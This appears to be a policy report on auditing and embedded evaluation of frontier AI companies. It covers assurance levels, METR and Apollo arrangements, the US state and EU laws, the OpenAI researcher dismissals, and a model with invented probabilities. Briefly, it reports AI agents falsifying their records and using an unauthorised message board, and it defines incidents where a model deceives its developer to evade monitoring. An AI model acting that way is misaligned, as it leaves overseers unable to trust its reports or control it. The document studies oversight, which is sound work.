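| Level | How the auditors work | What a reader could reasonably conclude |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | They examine a particular system for a limited time and rely heavily on information from the company | The system had the reported properties, provided the company's information was right |
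| AAL-2 | They see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company | The company's main claims hold up against direct evidence, though some still rest on trust |
| AAL-3 | They take little for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Errors and selective reporting are unlikely to have changed the conclusion, but skilled deception could have |
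| AAL-4 | They check continuously, using methods designed to work even against a company that is trying to deceive them | The company has not deceived the auditors about anything important |

The levels measure confidence in an audit's findings, not a company's safety, so an AAL-4 audit could show with little doubt that a company is dangerous. In January, the paper described AAL-1 as the highest level that current audits reach. It recommended AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as the next goal for the leading companies. Nobody can yet carry out an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit, for technical and organisational reasons.

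Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce contributed to the paper, and AVERI, which led it, exists to promote audits, so the paper is partly a case for more auditing made by people who work in the field. The scale is still useful, and none of the laws has anything like it. An Illinois auditor must describe her methods, but readers will have to judge for themselves how much the company could have hidden from her.

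### Would METR's or Apollo's work count?

METR's arrangement with Anthropic is close to AAL-2. METR has continuing access to internal tools and can talk to staff, so it can check much of what the company tells it. Apollo's pilot at OpenAI falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2 because Apollo can study training data and code in depth, but only to test four claims about selected models. Neither arrangement could rule out deception. This level of access doesn't make the work an audit, and the laws have several requirements that access can't meet.

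| Provision | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code: independent testing of a model for systemic risks | Could count for loss of control, if METR tests the model in question; someone else would have to cover biological weapons | Could count for part of loss of control, if the pilot includes the model in question |
| Illinois: a conclusion on compliance with Section 10 | Missing | Missing; none of the four claims is about OpenAI's published framework |
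| Illinois: no financial interest | Probably met, though the Act doesn't mention free use of models | Met if neither owns part of the other; a fee would be allowed |
| Illinois: all materials reasonably necessary | Mostly met; the ban on customer data and legally privileged documents could get in the way | Doubtful, because OpenAI can withhold material and chooses which staff Apollo meets |
| Illinois: an audit every year | Possible, since the access is continuing | Missing; the pilot lasts four months |
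| Illinois: a signed report on controls, methods and conflicts | METR would have to write one | Apollo's two reports would need a much wider scope |
| California AB 1405: registration from 2029 | Perhaps needed, if METR checks Anthropic's compliance with state law | Probably not needed for the present four claims |
| FRONTIER Act: compliance audit | Missing, for the same reason as in Illinois | Missing, for the same reason as in Illinois |
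| FRONTIER Act: assessment of adequacy | Similar to METR's reviews of risk reports, but broader, and METR would need a licence | Too narrow, and Apollo would need a licence |

The EU's requirement is the easiest for both to meet. Apollo's four months far exceed the 20 business days that are enough for most evaluations under the Code, and the Code doesn't rule out evaluators who work inside the company. But the requirement applies to particular models, so if Apollo spends the winter on models that OpenAI already has, OpenAI will still need someone to test its next model.

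In Illinois, the missing conclusion would be fairly easy to supply. Anthropic could ask METR to go through its framework each year, test each promise and sign a report. METR already has most of the access it would need, and the Act doesn't require an auditor to be an accountant. Whether METR should agree is a harder question, because six people who had to check ten subjects every year would have less time to look for problems that nobody had thought to write a rule about. It might be better for another firm to do the audit and use METR's findings as evidence. The Act doesn't forbid this, as long as that firm reaches its own conclusion.

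OpenAI would have to change more. An auditor who could speak only to employees OpenAI had approved might still get "all materials reasonably necessary", because the Act refers to materials and doesn't mention interviews. But OpenAI's right to withhold intellectual property conflicts with the Act, which lets a company control how the auditor handles trade secrets but doesn't let it withhold documents necessary for the audit. OpenAI could, for example, make the auditor read such a document in a locked room.

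Several points will stay unclear until a regulator or court decides them. The Illinois Act does not define "financial interest". METR uses Anthropic's models for free but owns no stake in the company, so the most natural reading would not disqualify METR. California's wider rule might, because METR has disclosed close personal relationships between its staff and employees of AI companies. METR's ordinary work at Anthropic might also count as a covered audit under AB 1405. California already requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so an evaluator who checks whether Anthropic follows its own is arguably assessing compliance with state law. If so, METR might have to register by 2029 to continue this work, even though no law requires the work.

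METR's present terms provide for more public disclosure than the Illinois law does. Anthropic can redact only narrow categories of information, and METR can tell the public when it disagrees. Under the Illinois Act, the company publishes the report and can remove any trade secret, as long as it describes and justifies the redaction. The auditor has no stated right to object in public, and a confidentiality agreement might prevent it from doing so. A company that replaced METR with an ordinary compliance auditor could satisfy the law while telling the public less.

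### The danger of paperwork

A common objection to compulsory audits is that auditors end up just collecting documents. An auditor could confirm that the company has a written policy on alarms, a manager responsible for it and a record that staff have completed the training, without ever opening the logs. PwC's reassuring report on Facebook's privacy controls shows that a large firm can miss serious problems. Companies may also assign their best safety staff to satisfying the auditor instead of making the models safer.

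*Frontier AI Auditing* acknowledges this objection and warns that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Its proposals include letting auditors choose their own tests, so that they don't just confirm the results of tests the company picked. Audit conclusions would also expire when the facts behind them changed. If an auditor approved the monitor in March and the company replaced it in April, the approval would lapse in April instead of lasting until the next year's audit.

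The paper also proposes a nonprofit body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects the firms that audit companies listed on American stock exchanges. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve the body's standards. Separately, funders would pay for studies of how good the audits are. Checking the auditors is the most convincing of the proposals, because the backchecks in Gujarat worked in a similar way. It would still require people who can tell a good AI audit from a bad one, and few people can.

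The FRONTIER Act would instead punish bad work after the fact. A verification organisation would lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives the organisation a strong reason to look hard for problems, but also a reason to fill every report with warnings and recommendations in case it needs one later. And because catastrophes are rare, a careless organisation might keep its licence for years before anything exposed it.

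Illinois relies on "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which barely exist for frontier AI. The Act doesn't appoint anyone to write them or to inspect the auditors. Until someone does, a firm could claim to have met the law's requirements after reading the alarm policy without opening the logs, and the company could hire that firm instead of one that would open them.

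## What must companies tell the public, and who can check it?

California and New York make large AI developers publish their safety rules and a report on every new model, but they don't require outside audits. California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Companies must also send officials reports on serious incidents and on the risks of using models internally, but the public has no right to see these reports.

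### What California and New York require

New York rewrote its law to match California's, so the two are nearly identical. Both use the same size thresholds as the Illinois law. The table is based on the Californian text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA, a database of AI laws, and on the amended bill from the New York State Senate.

| What the company must disclose | When | Who sees it |
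|---|---|---|
| Its framework for managing catastrophic risks | At all times; material changes within 30 days, with reasons | Everyone |
| A report on each new or substantially modified model | No later than release | Everyone |
| A summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every three months, unless the company arranges another schedule | State officials |
| Critical safety incidents | California: within 15 days; New York: within 72 hours | State officials |
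| Incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Within 24 hours | The police or another suitable authority |
| Its main owners and contacts (New York only) | Every two years, or when they change | State officials, who publish a list of the companies that have filed |

Every developer of a frontier model must report incidents and publish basic facts about a new model, such as its release date and intended uses. The other duties apply only to large developers.

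A large developer's report on a model must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". One sentence would probably satisfy that last requirement, because the company doesn't have to name the evaluators or say what access they had or what they concluded. The framework must describe the company's approach to using third parties, but neither law requires the company to use any.

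Neither law requires a public report until the company makes a model available to outsiders, and giving an evaluator access doesn't count. OpenAI therefore didn't have to publish one for the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from using that model internally, it would have had to send California a confidential summary.

#### Which incidents count

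Companies may not have to report some incidents that sound serious. Both laws define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk results in actual harm. The laws reserve that term for risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.
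- The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. It doesn't count if this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.

The Hugging Face attack would probably count only under the fourth heading, if at all. Some of the agents falsified their records, and the test was meant to measure hacking skill, not to provoke deception. But OpenAI would still have had to decide whether the episode showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and a company could defend either answer.

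The public might never learn which answer the company gave. California's officials will send legislators a yearly report of anonymised totals starting in January 2027, and New York's will start in January 2028. Few companies are large enough to have all these duties, so officials may have to keep the totals vague to avoid identifying any of them.

Members of the public can also report incidents, through a channel that each state must set up. An embedded evaluator who saw an incident could in principle report it this way, but her contract might forbid that, and neither law protects an evaluator who breaks a confidentiality agreement.

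#### What companies can withhold

A company may redact its public documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It has to describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody outside the company has to agree that the redaction was necessary. METR can dispute Anthropic's redactions in public, but readers of a redacted framework don't know enough to do the same.

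Like the Illinois law, both laws forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk and require large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a large developer promises in its framework that a person will investigate every alarm, and nobody does, it has broken the law.

The penalties are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), New York's original RAISE Act had maximum penalties of $10 million and $30 million, required a yearly outside audit, and banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments signed in March 2026 removed the audit and the ban.

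New York has since put more effort into reviewing what companies submit. A new office in its Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules on what companies must publish. The office has opened a registration portal, and on 17 November the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce AI laws, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, will help the office review companies' frameworks and will also evaluate AI systems itself, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

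The centre could become a useful overseer because the companies didn't choose it. But the Act gives it no right to see their records, so it may be able to spot vague promises in a framework but unable to tell whether a company has broken a promise.

#### The EU's published summaries

The EU's Code of Practice gives officials more information than the American laws do, and may give the public less. Companies that sign it send the AI Office their full safety frameworks and reports on their models, but they have to publish summaries only when doing so is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

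A published summary of a model report must describe, at a high level, the risk assessment results and the company's safeguards. The company can leave out anything that would weaken those safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It could also argue that a particular summary isn't necessary.

The American laws reduce this problem. California requires companies to publish the framework itself, with any redactions, rather than a summary, and people in the EU can read it too.

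### How much do companies disclose?

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of an annual study, found that companies disclosed less in 2025 than the year before. Developers' average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100. Part of the fall may come from changes in which companies the study covered and what it asked them, so the 18-point drop could overstate how much more secretive any one company became.

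The study scores developers' public answers to specific questions, giving a point for each answer that is complete enough. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows the scoring for Claude 4, a family of models from 2025. Anthropic received a point for naming its web crawler, the program that collects pages for training, and explaining how websites can opt out. It received no point on the question about the amount of training data, which it called proprietary.

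The scoring is strict. Anthropic disclosed that it cleaned its data with several methods, "including" removing duplicates and classifying documents. The scorers gave no point because the word "including" left the other methods unspecified. The first 18 points all concern training data, and Anthropic earned three of them.

The study covered five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all five ranked in the middle. The study's explanation is that large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. That seems right, since a detailed account of training data would help rivals and might attract copyright lawsuits.

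Companies were more open about their tests of models' capabilities and risks, but readers often couldn't learn much about the methods, repeat the tests or find out how much outsiders had taken part. Companies also said little about whether the training data contained test questions, which would inflate the scores.

The index measures whether a company has answered a question, not whether the answer is true, so a developer could earn a point by reporting the wrong figure for the size of its data. The index is also a poor guide to safety, because a company could describe its data fully and still ignore every alarm from its monitor.

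All the scores were final before October 2025, three months before SB 53 took effect, so they can't show whether the law has helped. The law probably won't raise scores much in this part of the index, because it requires no disclosure about training data. Anthropic could comply fully without gaining any of the 15 points it missed.

### What disclosure and embedded evaluation do for each other

A published claim is easier to test than one made in a private meeting, which the company could later revise. If a company has told the public that a person investigates every alarm, it can't later tell an evaluator that it meant only the serious ones. The evaluator can compare the logs with the published claim, and if they don't match, the bans on misleading statements may give an attorney general grounds to act.

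Some of the evidence behind a company's claims can't safely be made public. Suppose a company reports that its filters block nearly all dangerous questions about pathogens. The best evidence would be a list of the questions that got through, but that list would also help anyone who wanted to make a weapon. An evaluator can read the list, try other questions and tell the public whether the evidence supports the claim.

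When the evidence is confidential, an evaluator can inform the public only if she can publish her conclusion. Otherwise, the public has neither the evidence nor an independent opinion of it. Officials and directors may still benefit from a secret finding, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee should from Transluce's work on unreleased models. But customers can't act on it, other researchers can't challenge it, and legislators can't use it to decide whether the law needs to change.

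Evaluators could also improve the reports that only officials see. Every three months, a large developer sends California a summary of its own assessment of the risks from internal use. Officials have no copy of the full assessment to compare with the summary. An embedded evaluator may well have read it and could confirm that the summary is fair, but neither state's law requires this.

### Checking one claim from Anthropic's August report

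For example, Anthropic claimed in its August 2026 risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled the pace. A reader with no special access can begin with the wording. "Doubled" here means twice as fast as Anthropic would have worked without AI, a pace nobody observed. The reader can look for an explanation of how Anthropic made the estimate and object if it is thin.

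She can also look up when Anthropic released its models and how they scored on public tests. If the scores were rising twice as fast this year as last, that wouldn't disprove the claim, because the company might have used more computing power or hired more people. Scores rising at the old rate wouldn't confirm it either, because Anthropic might have had much better models that it hadn't released.

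| Question | What a reader can use | What an embedded evaluator could use |
|---|---|---|
| How fast are the models improving? | Scores and dates of released models | Scores of unreleased models too |
| Did more computing power or more staff cause it? | Rough estimates from outside | Internal records of both |
| How much time does AI save the staff? | Whatever the company publishes from its surveys | Individual answers, samples of the work and interviews |
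| How fast would the research go without AI? | No direct evidence | A trial in which staff do some tasks, chosen at random, without AI |

The last row would be hard to estimate even with inside access, because Anthropic would have to let staff work more slowly on some tasks, and a trial of a few weeks would miss benefits that build up over months. Inside access would still give a much better estimate, though not an exact figure.

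METR had evidence of the first three kinds when it concluded in November that the public report understated the acceleration. Readers know about this correction only because METR was free to publish it.

The correction doesn't mean Anthropic broke the law. A claim about the pace of research may not count as a statement about catastrophic risk, and SB 53 excuses reasonable mistakes made in good faith. To rule out such a mistake, an investigator would need to know what the report's writers believed in August, and the best sources for that are the company's staff and their messages.

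### Protection for staff who speak up

Staff may know about a problem long before an evaluator does. SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a concern to the attorney general, a federal authority, their managers or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem, and the company can't punish them for it or use a contract to stop them.

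The employee must have reasonable cause to believe, though she need not be right, either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk or that the company has broken SB 53's disclosure rules.

If the company fires her and she sues, she must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the decision. The company must then prove, to the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps employees, because the company holds most of the records about why it acted. A court can also order temporary relief while the case continues, and the company may have to pay her legal fees if she wins.

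Large developers must also run an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously. The person who reports a concern gets monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports every quarter, except any that accuse them personally.

SB 53's whistleblower protections leave out many people who might notice a problem. An engineer whose job has nothing to do with safety incidents isn't a covered employee, though California's general whistleblower law protects her if she reports a violation of the law to the authorities. SB 53 also doesn't protect disclosures to journalists, independent researchers or outside evaluators. If an engineer tells a METR evaluator that her manager ordered staff to ignore an alarm, SB 53 doesn't protect her for doing so, even if the evaluator works inside the company.

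New York offers whistleblowers less protection. The original RAISE Act protected employees, contractors and corporate officers who raised safety concerns, but Cooley notes that the amended version removed that section.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would reach further. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. As introduced, it would cover contractors as well as employees and protect reports to federal agencies and Congress.

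### OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three people for mishandling sensitive information. Its statement, in The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, did not name them. The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety or alignment. Some of the conduct at issue involved an outside organisation that evaluates AI models.

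#### The researchers' account

Korbak, OpenAI's contact for the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that the company told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave him no further details. He added that talking to METR was his job.

Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, meaning people can still follow what the systems are doing and why. According to Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, the three fired researchers wrote in an open letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

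They addressed the letter to OpenAI's board members and its safety bodies, including the Safety and Security Committee. They urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside evaluators, and warned that how it had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging staff from speaking openly.

#### OpenAI's account

OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October in a note, published in full in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust that went beyond what the letter described. They denied that the decisions were related to raising safety concerns, and promised that OpenAI would stay "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. They also repeated the company's commitment to embedding outside assessors.

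#### What nobody has established

Published reports don't identify what information the researchers shared or who received it, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*, which relays the Wall Street Journal's reporting. It is therefore unclear whether Korbak gave METR something it wasn't entitled to see, or whether the dispute was about how he sent it. OpenAI hasn't explained what the further breach of trust was.

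The researchers' public posts give OpenAI's denial some support. On 10 September Balesni wrote that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. A day later Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy that he was allowed to say so. OpenAI didn't fire them at the time. But a company can tolerate such posts and still punish people for being too open with evaluators, who could do much more with inside information than readers of a post could.

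SB 53 might not have helped the three even if their account is accurate. Their work probably made them covered employees. But METR isn't on the list of those they could safely report to, and sending technical details to an evaluator isn't the same as reporting a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law.

The Safety and Security Committee could resolve much of the dispute without revealing secrets. It could ask an outside lawyer to read the messages and then publish whether the evaluator received anything it had no right to see and whether the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI had clearly explained to them.

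Until someone does this, other employees have to guess what they can safely say. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were worried the company would search their personal phones for messages to the three or to third parties, according to CNBC. His account is second-hand, and he has a grievance. But thezvi points out that the dismissals, justified or not, may discourage staff from talking to outside evaluators.

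Written rules on what staff may tell evaluators would reduce the guesswork. California could also expand SB 53's list of recipients of protected disclosures to include evaluators whom a company has admitted. The company would already have trusted them with confidential information, so the added risk of a leak would be small.

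## Can embedded evaluation replace the other forms of oversight?

Embedded evaluation can't replace regulators, because an evaluator who finds a problem has no power to make the company fix it. It can't replace independent researchers either, since a few people inside one company will miss things that outsiders notice. Few people claim that it could replace all other oversight. People disagree about how much legislation it needs to support it, and about whether it makes that legislation less likely.

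### The case for leaving it to private experts

David Sacks has doubts about METR, but he likes the idea of outside audits. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) reports that after the companies signed the White House Accord, he praised them for "imposing new internal controls and external audits". He thought this was far better than waiting years for an international agreement that would probably never come. Earlier in September, a White House official made a similar case in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026), saying that companies have the most expertise in AI and are free to slow down their own models if they think the situation is so dire.

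The best argument for this view is speed. Anthropic agreed terms with METR about a month after Amodei's essay. Illinois passed its audit law this summer, and the first audit won't happen until 2028. Legislators also have to decide in advance what auditors should look for. Few of them would have thought to ask whether AI agents were using an unauthorised message board, but a private evaluator can add that question the day she hears about it. METR has also shown that an evaluator can criticise its host without a law to back it up.

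The argument is weaker on what happens after a bad finding. A company that learns its monitor is unreliable may have to delay a model while its rivals release theirs. A former official of the committee that screens foreign investment in the United States argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the Accord does not change the companies' commercial incentives. In the Accord, the companies say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the controls. The official would have struck both words from a binding agreement because nobody can show that a company has broken a commitment worded that way.

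Henry Papadatos, who runs the nonprofit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts were good but depended on their goodwill, which he didn't think was enough. He seems right, because a company with a lot to hide can decline to let anyone in.

### Evaluation as one part of a larger system

Evaluators mostly don't want embedded evaluation to replace other forms of oversight. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), the September letter from AI Evaluator Forum that asked for "meaningfully independent" evaluators, calls embedding "a complement to, rather than a replacement for" broader oversight. It also asks companies for more public transparency and wider access for independent researchers. Papadatos and Miles Brundage signed it, as did people from METR, Transluce and SecureBio. In *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research was enthusiastic about embedding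 but warned that it "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on companies' decisions.

Amodei also wants more than voluntary evaluation. In a June essay he argued that testing by qualified third parties should be mandatory for frontier models and that government should be able to block a release, as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee quotes the essay and summarises a framework that Anthropic published with it. Under the framework, developers would have to engage an evaluator with no financial interest in them, who would publish a review of their latest risk report and say whether the redactions were appropriate. Every large developer would then have to undergo something like METR's reviews of Anthropic.

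People who hold this view can point out that evaluators know things regulators don't, but lack regulators' power. However, having both evaluators and regulators doesn't help much if the evaluators can't tell the regulators what they have found.

#### Regulatory markets

A regulatory market is meant to combine private expertise with state authority. The government decides what results it wants, such as a low risk of catastrophe, and licenses private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. Companies then hire one of these organisations. This spares legislators from writing technical rules that may soon be out of date. Fathom proposed a version of this in 2025, and the FRONTIER Act uses the same idea.

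Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that evaluators need government oversight because without it they could become dependent on the big developers for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". But a licence alone doesn't remove that dependence if developers still choose and pay the evaluator, as plants in Gujarat did with their auditors.

Licensing helps if the government revokes the licences of organisations that do bad work. Under the Great American AI Act, the June draft that the FRONTIER Act came from, a federal centre would have reviewed audit results and could have suspended or revoked licences. Its officials would have needed to recognise a bad audit. The California Chamber of Commerce made a similar objection to an early version of SB 813, arguing that seven commissioners couldn't have the expertise to set AI standards for everything from health care to cybersecurity.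 The Chamber represents companies that might have to pay for the audits, but it was probably right.

### Do companies get credit for scrutiny they control?

Some critics think voluntary evaluation could make oversight worse. Mother Jones found it telling that OpenAI and its assessors describe their investigations as "collaborations" leading to "shared standards". According to thezvi, all three safety researchers OpenAI fired have said that the pilots' design makes it easy for the company to hide things. If they are right, the public could be worse off than with no evaluators, because people would believe that someone had checked the company.

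An evaluator's involvement can reassure people about things the evaluator never checked. Tom's Guide gives the example of METR, which assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could accelerate AI research. METR said explicitly that its summary didn't assess the model's alignment. It also disclosed that Anthropic could review and edit the summary, though METR approved the final text. A customer who hears only that METR assessed the model could easily assume that METR found it well behaved.

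Embedded evaluation doesn't always improve a company's image, however. Anthropic would have looked better in November if it had not let METR compare its public report with the private one. The critics' argument is most convincing where evaluators can't publish freely, because a company can then advertise the evaluation and withhold the findings.

### Has voluntary evaluation delayed legislation?

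The crowding-out argument is that voluntary evaluation makes legislators less likely to act, because someone already seems to be dealing with the problem. There is no good evidence that voluntary evaluation has either delayed or hastened legislation.

Congress was stuck on AI legislation before the companies signed the Accord on 29 September. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 13 September that such legislation couldn't be rushed (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). On 16 September, Senator Rand Paul blocked a bill that would have required a "kill switch" in advanced AI, arguing that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing broad requirements (News, *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The same day, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold,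 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections was almost gone. In the early morning of 29 September, hours before the signing, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that bipartisan talks in the Senate had stalled too.

On 1 October, after the signing, Belmore (2026) reported in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a Republican had blocked a bill from Senator Mark Warner. The timing fits the crowding-out argument, but Paul's objection two weeks earlier shows that Republicans didn't need the Accord as a reason to block AI bills.

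Amodei and Altman had already made voluntary promises on 12 September, before the Accord and the other events, so the dates can't rule out some influence on Congress. But Amodei's promise seems unlikely to have persuaded legislators to relax, since he made it in an essay warning of disaster and asking governments to act.

The White House's choice of the Accord is a more plausible case of crowding out. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in July the administration was considering an independent regulator for AI models, based on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers. By the end of September it had instead chosen the Accord, which *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026) describes as a light regulatory approach. Trump told reporters at the time that "there should be tremendous self-regulation"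 (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

Outside evaluation made self-regulation easier to defend. But the administration also believed that regulation would help China overtake the United States, so it might have dropped the idea of a regulator even without such evaluation.

Voluntary schemes might hasten legislation. Ben Buchanan helped write the voluntary commitments that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023. He told Sanger that the administration knew pledges wouldn't be enough, so it followed them with an executive order. The order wasn't legislation, though, and Trump later overrode it.

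A successful year of embedded evaluation at Anthropic or OpenAI would also weaken an old argument against compulsory audits, that the auditing field is too undeveloped. Before this year's laws, legislators had removed audit requirements from several California bills, including SB 53. Industry groups opposing another bill called the AI auditing field "virtually non-existent", and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee thought the lack of a framework for auditors was the main obstacle. Representative Sam Liccardo told a conference in September that both large developers and safety advocates already supported third-party auditing, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). But the September promises can't have led to the Illinois and California laws, which had been adopted by then.

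### A simple model with invented numbers

Oversight corrects a problem only if somebody sees it and reports it to someone who can act, and that person then acts. The table gives an invented probability for each step, assuming the earlier steps succeeded. Multiplying the three probabilities gives the chance that a serious problem gets fixed.

| Arrangement | Somebody sees it | She reports it to someone able to act | That person acts | The problem gets fixed |
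|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded team alone | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.14 |
| Embedded team with a duty to report to a regulator that can order changes | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.504 |
| The same, but companies withdraw access in a third of serious cases | 0.47 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.34 |
| Regulator without an embedded team | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.14 |

None of these figures comes from data. They show only how the steps affect one another.

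With these numbers, an embedded team alone gets 14 of every 100 serious problems fixed. Even if better access let the team see every problem, only 20 would be fixed (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2). A duty to report raises the number fixed from 14 to about 50 without the team seeing anything new. The regulator alone does no better than the team alone, because it rarely learns of a problem.

Companies might respond to a reporting duty by keeping evaluators away from their worst problems. If they did this in a third of serious cases, the chance of evaluators seeing a serious problem would fall from 0.7 to about 0.47, and about 34 in 100 serious problems would get fixed. The duty would do more harm than good only if companies withdrew access in more than about 72% of serious cases.

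That depends on the regulator acting on reports. If it acted on only 40% of them, as the company in the table's first row does, and companies withdrew access in a third of cases, the result would be 0.17, which is hardly better than with no duty at all.

#### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest simplification is treating all problems alike. A company may try hardest to hide the problems that would cost most to fix, so an evaluator who sees 70% of problems could still miss most of the worst ones. The figures for the embedded team might also be too low for OpenAI, where Transluce will report to a committee that can halt a release.

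The model also can't show what happens when overseers share blind spots. Suppose, again with invented figures, that independent researchers find 30% of problems and embedded evaluators find 70%. If the two groups' findings are statistically independent, together they miss 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of problems and find 79%. The total stays at 70% if the researchers find only problems the evaluators also find, and reaches 100% if they find exactly the ones the evaluators miss.

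The overlap between evaluators and the companies they evaluate is a reason for concern. AI safety is a small field, and Curi noted that an Anthropic employee recently left to work at METR. Evaluators also use the companies' models in their own work, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, and a second team using the same model might make the same mistakes.

Researchers from other fields would probably add more. Experts argued in a report for California that thousands of outsiders were willing to test AI for risks and had "unmatched diversity" compared with company teams, according to *California is trying to regulate its AI giants — again*.

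The model leaves out timing, so a fix that arrives after the harm counts as a success. A regulator could also order a costly change in response to a false alarm. A company might take more care because evaluators are watching, or less care because it expects them to catch its mistakes. Nobody has measured either effect in AI companies.

### Ways to connect evaluators, researchers and regulators

#### Let a regulator appoint the evaluators

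Brundage's rule is that companies should pay evaluators but not select them. Someone else would have to select them, and a regulator is the obvious candidate. The EU can already appoint experts for its own evaluations.

The government would have to build an office that understood the work well enough to choose good people, which would be expensive and slow. It might also choose evaluators for political reasons. Some White House officials already think existing evaluators are too close to the AI companies, according to Curi. Critics have also singled out people at METR for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much research on AI risk. An administration that distrusted the movement could exclude some of the most capable evaluators. Letting an independent board with fixed terms choose would be safer than leaving the choice to ministers or the White House.

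#### Make evaluators report serious findings

A duty to report would most strengthen the steps that look weakest in the model. The Great American AI Act came close to creating one, since it would have sent verification organisations' results to the federal centre, which could have referred cases to the Attorney General. *Frontier AI Auditing* also suggests giving regulators full, unredacted reports in some cases. The regulator would then need the power to act. According to WLRN, the FRONTIER Act as introduced would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk".

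Regulators would need staff who could read the reports, and legislators would have to define a serious finding, which is difficult. The EU already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but lawyers disagree about what counts as one. Uncertainty about the rule may be part of the reason OpenAI didn't report an incident involving RubyGems, a public library of software, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Evaluators could face the same uncertainty, and they might also anger their host by reporting too much.

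The strongest objection to requiring evaluators to report to the government is that staff would speak less freely to them. An engineer who tells an evaluator that a monitor was off for a week may be admitting her own mistake. She might mention it over lunch if she expects the evaluator to help get it fixed, but not if the evaluator has to tell the government. This would be a real loss because staff "tell you what you're missing", as Sydney Von Arx told Boise State Public Radio.

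Evaluators could limit the damage by reporting only serious dangers and leaving out names, though a company can often guess who talked. The law could also protect staff who speak to evaluators. If staff silence cut the chance of seeing a problem from 0.7 to 0.5, the model would still give 0.36, well above the 0.14 for an embedded team alone. Nobody knows how large the effect would be, but a pilot could measure it by counting the leads that staff bring to evaluators before and after the duty begins.

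#### Give researchers a protected way to pass on leads

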